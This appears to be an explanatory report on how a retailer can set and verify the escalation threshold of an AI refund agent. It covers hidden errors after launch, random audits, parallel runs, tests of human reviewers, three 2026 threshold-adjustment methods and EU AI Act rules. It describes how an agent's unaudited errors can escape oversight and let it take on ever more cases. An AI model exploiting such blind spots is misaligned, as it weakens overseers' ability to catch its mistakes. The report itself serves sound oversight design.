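Rare classes take many labels to cover because nobody knows a case's class before labelling it. In a simulation with 345 classes, the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Labelling about 31,400 random cases would have given 91 per class if all classes were equally common, but in the simulation it left 59% of them without a usable cut-off.

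The retailer can see some groups of refund requests in advance, such as those for each product type, but not others. Suppose it sells eight types of product and wants a 5% limit for each, with 95% confidence in all eight together. It can select requests by product type, so it needs 99 labels for each type, or 792 in total, if it finds no errors.

Testing a limit on how often the agent approves requests that should be refused takes many more labels, because only 20 of the 500 past requests in band A should have been refused. At that rate, the retailer would have to label about 1,475 requests from band A to find 59 that should be refused.

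### Errors that stay hidden after launch

After launch, the overseer labels only escalated cases. Ulichney and Coston call this the selective labels problem, a term they credit to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). It arises wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. In medicine, for example, a prediction model can influence which patients get a follow-up test, and therefore which of its mistakes doctors discover.

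The correction for biased labels works only if every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. With an escalation threshold, cases the agent handles itself have no chance of being labelled, so there are no labels from those cases to reweight.

If the retailer launches with the agent handling bands A and B, reviewers would see 450 of every 1,000 requests and find that the agent had proposed the wrong decision on about 158 of them. They would find the same number in world 1 and world 2, because the two worlds differ only in band B, and the 25 extra errors there in world 2 would never reach a reviewer.

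Complaints are a poor substitute for labels. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report a refund they shouldn't have received, so a retailer that relied on complaints would miss most of the refunds granted in error.

Random audits solve the problem by giving every handled case a known chance of being labelled. If the retailer handles 550 of every 1,000 requests and audits 10% of them, it labels 55 and counts each error it finds as ten. It can audit some groups more heavily, such as requests about new products, as long as it records the rate for each group and weights the errors accordingly. The retailer should use random numbers to pick the cases, because staff who choose for themselves will tend to pick requests that look suspicious.

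### Running the agent in parallel

The retailer can collect these labels before the agent affects any customer. In a parallel run, the agent scores and decides every request at the new shop, but staff make the real decisions without seeing its proposals. This costs as much as escalating everything, and it provides labels for requests in all four bands. A run of about 1,040 requests would include the 311 from band A that the larger audit needs.

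However, staff decisions are imperfect labels. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 12% of requests in band A, the agent is wrong on 2%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The agent and the reviewers would disagree on 13.5% of requests, and an audit that treated the reviewers as always right would reject a good agent.

A senior reviewer could settle the disagreements between the agent and the staff. In 300 requests from band A, there would be about 41 disagreements, and the agent would be wrong in about 5 of them. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss fewer than one error on average, but this assumes that the staff's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the staff don't know about the local rule on electronics either, they and the agent will approve the same requests, and nobody will check them.

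A parallel run provides little evidence about how the overseer will perform, because after launch reviewers will see mostly hard requests, perhaps with the agent's proposal attached. It is also less useful for long tasks, because it won't show where the agent's own steps would have led.

### Testing the overseer

The retailer can measure how accurately the overseer judges requests by adding some with known answers to the review queue, much as Anthropic used dangerous commands to test people supervising its coding agent.

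The number of test cases needed depends on the decision they have to support. Under the cost rule, cases in bands C and D should go to reviewers only if the reviewers' error rates are below 11.5% in band C and 36.5% in band D. If reviewers make no mistakes, 25 test cases from band C and 7 from band D are enough to show this with 95% confidence. If they make some mistakes, the test needs more cases. For example, five errors in 100 cases from band C would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 10%, which is still below 11.5%.

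A few details determine whether the result will carry over to real work:

- Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell test cases from real ones, or they will take more care with them.
- The known answers have to be right under the new shop's rules, so the retailer must check past decisions against the new policy first.
- If reviewers will see the agent's proposals after launch, the test should show them too, and enough of them should be wrong to reveal reviewers who accept proposals unread.
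- The queue should be as long as the retailer expects it to be after launch.

### Updating the threshold from feedback

Three methods from 2026 start from a provisional setting and adjust it during use. They differ in the feedback they need and in how they protect the first cases.

| Method | Feedback needed | Protection for the first cases | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | A verdict on every case, including those the agent doesn't handle | The agent handles nothing until a threshold passes a test | Selective risk stays near or below the limit at all times |
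| Calibrated Collective Oversight | The loss after every action | Only a cautious starting value | The average loss approaches the target or falls below it |
| TimelyDAgger | The expert's first actions after each takeover | A threshold from successful source runs | Nothing about errors |

#### Waiting for proof

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, keep a running score for each candidate threshold. The score starts at 1 and works like a gambler's account, betting that selective risk is below the limit α. After each case the agent would have handled at that threshold, the method multiplies the score by:

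1 − λ × (error − α)

Here "error" is 1 if the agent was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. If selective risk is at or above the limit, the score doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. A large score is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe. The agent uses the most permissive threshold whose score has passed a set level. It releases nothing until at least one threshold's score has passed that level.

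This test stays valid however often the retailer looks at the results, unlike an ordinary audit. It requires a verdict on every case, including those the agent holds back, which for refunds means a full parallel run. Khosravi and Huo used automatic checks in their tests, such as comparing an answer with a known one. They also describe a version that checks a random share of cases but takes longer to approve a threshold.

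None of Khosravi and Huo's 480 main test streams exceeded the limit. For each of eight benchmarks, they highlight a limit between 5% and 25%, and at these limits the agent acted on 52.7% of cases on average. The limit also held in all 100 streams where the model continued to train during use. In 16 further settings, they put the cases in deliberately difficult orders. No stream exceeded the limit there either, but in nine of those settings the agent never acted.

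The wait can be long when the limit is low. With a 5% limit, four candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, a score has to reach 160. If the bets follow the paper's formula, an agent with a 2% error rate would need about 5,100 requests from band A to reach that score, or 17,000 in all at the new shop. With the largest bet the formula permits, it would need only about 440 from band A, so a designer with a low limit should consider betting more.

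Khosravi and Huo shortened the wait by starting the scores on labelled calibration cases. The retailer shouldn't do this with its old requests, because that would assume the agent is as accurate at the new shop as it is on those requests.

#### Correcting after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent act from the start and make it more cautious after each mistake. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, several weaker models rate each action the agent could take. The agent pays a penalty if an action's ratings differ from those of a safe default, which for the refund agent would be to escalate. The weight on the penalty, λ, changes after every case:

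new λ = old λ + step size × (loss − target)

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the target is 5%, each mistake raises λ 19 times as much as each case without a mistake lowers it. Escalated cases count as zero loss, so for the refund agent this would control the joint error rate, not selective risk.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss after n cases, whatever order the cases come in:

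average loss ≤ target + [(safe λ − starting λ) / step size + 1] / n

The safe λ is the value above which the agent always chooses the default. Suppose it is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the target is 5%. The limit after 100 cases is then 16% if λ starts at 0 and 6% if it starts at 1. A designer who cares about the first hundred customers should therefore start with the agent escalating everything.

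Overman and Bayati started from 0 in a text-based adventure game in which players can lie, steal or cause harm. Over 100 steps, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to average violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for an agent without oversight. The method tracked its targets well, but it learned by making mistakes early on. Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

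The update also requires feedback on every mistake. If the retailer counted each unaudited refund decision as correct, λ would keep falling despite the agent's unseen errors, and the agent would handle more and more requests. Late feedback is less of a problem. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D cases adds at most D/n to the limit.

#### Learning from takeovers

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold at which a robot asks an expert to take over. The robot's software measures how far its internal signals are from those in successful demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues set the first threshold by taking the highest reading from each successful source run and choosing a value that few of those runs exceed.

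When a reading passes the threshold, the expert controls the robot until the task ends. For the expert's first few actions, the robot's software predicts what it would have done. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the takeover came too late, and the method makes the next takeover easier to trigger. If there was nothing to undo and the robot would have done much the same as the expert, the takeover came too early, and the method makes the next one harder to trigger.

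TimelyDAgger is meant to collect useful training data. In one task with a fixed total of expert actions, the retrained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. TimelyDAgger led to the highest success rate after retraining in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. The experts in these simulations were programs that the researchers assumed could always finish the task.

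The threshold doesn't change after a run without a takeover, even if the robot fails, so a robot that is confidently wrong never learns to ask for help sooner. This is the selective labels problem again. The retailer could compare reviewers' decisions with the agent's proposals in the same way, but it would still need to randomly audit requests the agent handled on its own.

### What the law requires

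European law requires evidence but doesn't specify how much. For high-risk AI systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the EU AI Act's rules on risk management, requires testing before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Those thresholds are criteria for passing the test, such as a 5% limit on selective risk, and some of the testing may take place in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and decide not to use its output. Technical standards may eventually provide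 specific numbers, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Partly because of that delay, an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas reported the regulation's July 2026 publication in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but providers of high-risk systems will have to choose their own error limits and sample sizes, and a record like the one above would help to justify those choices.
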